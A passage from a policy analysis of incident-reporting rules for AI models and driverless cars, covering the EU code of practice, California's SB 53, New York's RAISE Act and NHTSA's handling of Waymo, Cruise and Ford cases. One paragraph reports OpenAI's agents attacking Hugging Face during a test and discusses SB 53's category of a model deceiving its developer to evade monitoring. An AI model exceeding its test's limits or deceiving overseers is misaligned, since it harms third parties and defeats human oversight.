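- 15 days for other serious harm.

Developers who follow the code also send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The reports must include a root-cause analysis covering the model's outputs, the inputs that led to them and any safeguards that failed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is binding but much narrower. A *critical safety incident* has to involve one of these:

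- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

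The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a hard case under this law. Nobody died or was hurt, so only the last category could apply. The agents were taking a test, but it was designed to measure how well they exploited software, not whether they would escape the test. Lawyers could argue either way, and they would also have to decide whether the attack increased catastrophic risk. The EU code fits better because it names cyberattacks, and its five-day reporting period would have begun by 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents with the attack. It is also debatable whether the code covers a test of an unreleased model. It is unclear from public accounts whether OpenAI reported the attack under either set of rules.

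New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a voluntary framework for reporting AI incidents. It lists 29 items that a report might contain, seven of them essential, so that different countries' records can be compared.

### Deviations without a collision

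Waymo did not have to report the school-bus events to NHTSA before deciding on a recall and, as far as the filings show, did not have to report the freeway events of spring 2026 either. The standing general order requires a report only when there is a physical impact. Waymo says the school-bus behaviour caused no collisions, and its construction-zone report mentions none.

NHTSA learned about Waymo's school bus problem from outsiders. It recorded media reports as the reason for opening its investigation, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district also sent the agency a letter. Waymo's monitoring had detected an event before the investigation began, but no standing rule required the company to report it. Once the investigation was open, NHTSA had the power to demand records and used it.

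The system works differently when a car hits somebody. In January 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation after a single crash, in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) cites a report under the general order as the reason, so the agency didn't have to wait for a bystander's video.

The earlier Cruise investigation suggests how much a crash-based reporting duty misses. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025), five of Cruise's 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians involved a collision. Two crash reports helped prompt the investigation, as did two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks, which the general order would not have captured.

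Several groups asked NHTSA in spring 2026 to widen the order, and it declined. It said near-miss reports would add to the burden on companies and that it also learns from complaints and the media. The reports would indeed add work, because a fleet that drives two million miles a week has many close encounters. Companies would also have to agree with the agency on how close an encounter must be to require a report. If each of the 1,113 Cruise conflicts had needed a two-hour report, the reports would have taken about 2,200 hours, more than a tenth of the reporting time NHTSA now expects from the whole industry in a year.

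NHTSA could widen the reporting duty without covering every near miss. It could require a report whenever a driverless car passes a stop arm or enters a closed lane, or whenever a company restricts its fleet or issues a hotfix for safety reasons. These events are rare and easy to define, and the company usually knows about them already. If a car fails to recognise a stop arm and passes it, though, the company wouldn't know to report this unless somebody complained.

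The agency has since faced another pattern that crash reports capture poorly. On 8 July 2026 it wrote to developers that driverless cars had repeatedly driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances and fire engines. RTTNews' *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) reports that NHTSA rejected the idea that these were rare "edge cases" and asked for proposed solutions by the end of the month. The agency is also working on standards and tests for how automated cars should behave. According to Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, the agency said it would keep handling individual incidents through recalls and enforcement.

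### Companies that do not look, and reports the public cannot read

A reporting duty that begins with "notice" of a crash favours companies that collect little data. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, cites two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not designed this process to transmit information about crashes. It learned of a death in San Antonio two weeks later from a social media post, and of one in Philadelphia a month later from federal investigators. Consumer Reports wants any company technically able to monitor its vehicles to be required to find and report such crashes.

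NHTSA replied that its definition already includes information from any source and in any form. That is true but doesn't address the complaint, because a company must report whatever information it receives, but the definition doesn't require it to look for any.

The gap matters less for robotaxis, whose operators track every car, but it may matter a great deal for AI models. California's 15-day reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident, so a developer that doesn't monitor how its agents behave in internal tests will find fewer incidents to report.

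Carmakers think the same definition is far too broad. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says companies have to review every crash they hear of to find the few they must report, and that early accounts are often ambiguous. It points to an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year that makers submitted under a separate federal reporting programme between 2018 and 2022, though many of those involved cars without driver assistance. It asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 systems, ignore minor damage, allow five business days instead of five calendar days, and count only crashes within five seconds of the system being on. NHTSA rejected all four requests. It kept the 30-second window to allow for handovers between car and driver, and for drivers' confusion about whether they or the car are in control.

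The public sees less than NHTSA does, because companies can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and all or part of the narrative. Consumer Reports objects mostly to the hidden narratives. Hiding the version is at least as serious for anyone judging a fleet-wide fix, because they can't tell whether a car had received the new software before it crashed.

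NHTSA also does not collect mileage with the reports, so they are not enough on their own to calculate a crash rate. The agency says it designed the order as an early warning, not a scorecard. The Alliance agrees that the data cannot support fair comparisons and treats this as a reason to doubt the value of collecting them, but it is at least as good a reason to collect mileage as well.

### Whether the deadlines favour a quick fix

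Under the US defect rules, a company benefits from fixing a defect before reporting it. The reporting deadline runs from the company's own decision that a defect exists, so it can update every car and then file a recall for a problem it describes as solved. Waymo could state in its school-bus report that all 3,067 vehicles already had the remedy and that no further schedule was necessary.

This incentive is not bad in itself, because children near a school bus are better off if the company spends its first weeks on the software rather than the paperwork. The weakness is that the progress reports NHTSA requires after a recall give the number of vehicles repaired but not the number of incidents after the repair. Waymo had repaired all its vehicles before the first report was due, and it has no fixed date by which to explain any later incidents. NHTSA formally set out to identify the causes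 of the later school-bus incidents in November 2026, almost a year after the update.

School districts had recorded about twice as many incidents as the 12 citations that Waymo linked to the defect. If Waymo had been required to give a cause for each known incident in its recall report, or say that the cause was unknown, NHTSA could have seen as early as December how many incidents the hotfix might not cover.

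A company can also fix a fault without reporting it. A petition that NHTSA received in June 2026 alleges that Ford knew why certain truck and van engines were failing and released a software patch that raised their idle speed, but did not recall the vehicles. NHTSA has not decided whether to investigate, and the allegation may be wrong. These vehicles have human drivers, but an operator that updates its own fleet overnight could do the same, and anyone else would be even less likely to notice. China's requirement to file updates in advance addresses this problem.

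Early filing also has a drawback, because the company may not yet know how far the fault extends. In February 2025 Volvo Trucks recalled 13 electric trucks for loose hardware in their battery packs. It expanded the recall to 77, then 142, and by July to 174. Other makers that used packs from the same supplier also expanded their recalls, often after failures in vehicles outside the original recall, and NHTSA is now investigating how the companies decided which vehicles to include. Still, the owners of the first 13 trucks were better off with an early warning than with a complete one in July. A robotaxi company can usually tell how many vehicles are affected, since they all run the same software, but it is more likely to get the cause wrong.

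NHTSA wants crash reports quickly, while the evidence is fresh, and says that independently verifying each one would delay them. It also says it can investigate further and doesn't rely only on companies' own accounts. Carmakers fairly object that first accounts can be ambiguous, but this is a better argument for adding a later report than for delaying the first.

EU aviation law, the code of practice for AI models and China's road-trial rules all require a quick notice first and an explanation later. The company can fix the fault in between. To protect the evidence, Article 73 of the AI Act also requires a provider to inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the AI system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

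A deadline for explaining an incident can do harm if it leads a company to name a cause before it has found one. Airbus told the public within a month that intense solar radiation could have corrupted the A320's data, and specialists disputed the sun's role within days. The three-month deadline in EU aviation law applies only "in principle", so an organisation can still say that it doesn't know yet.
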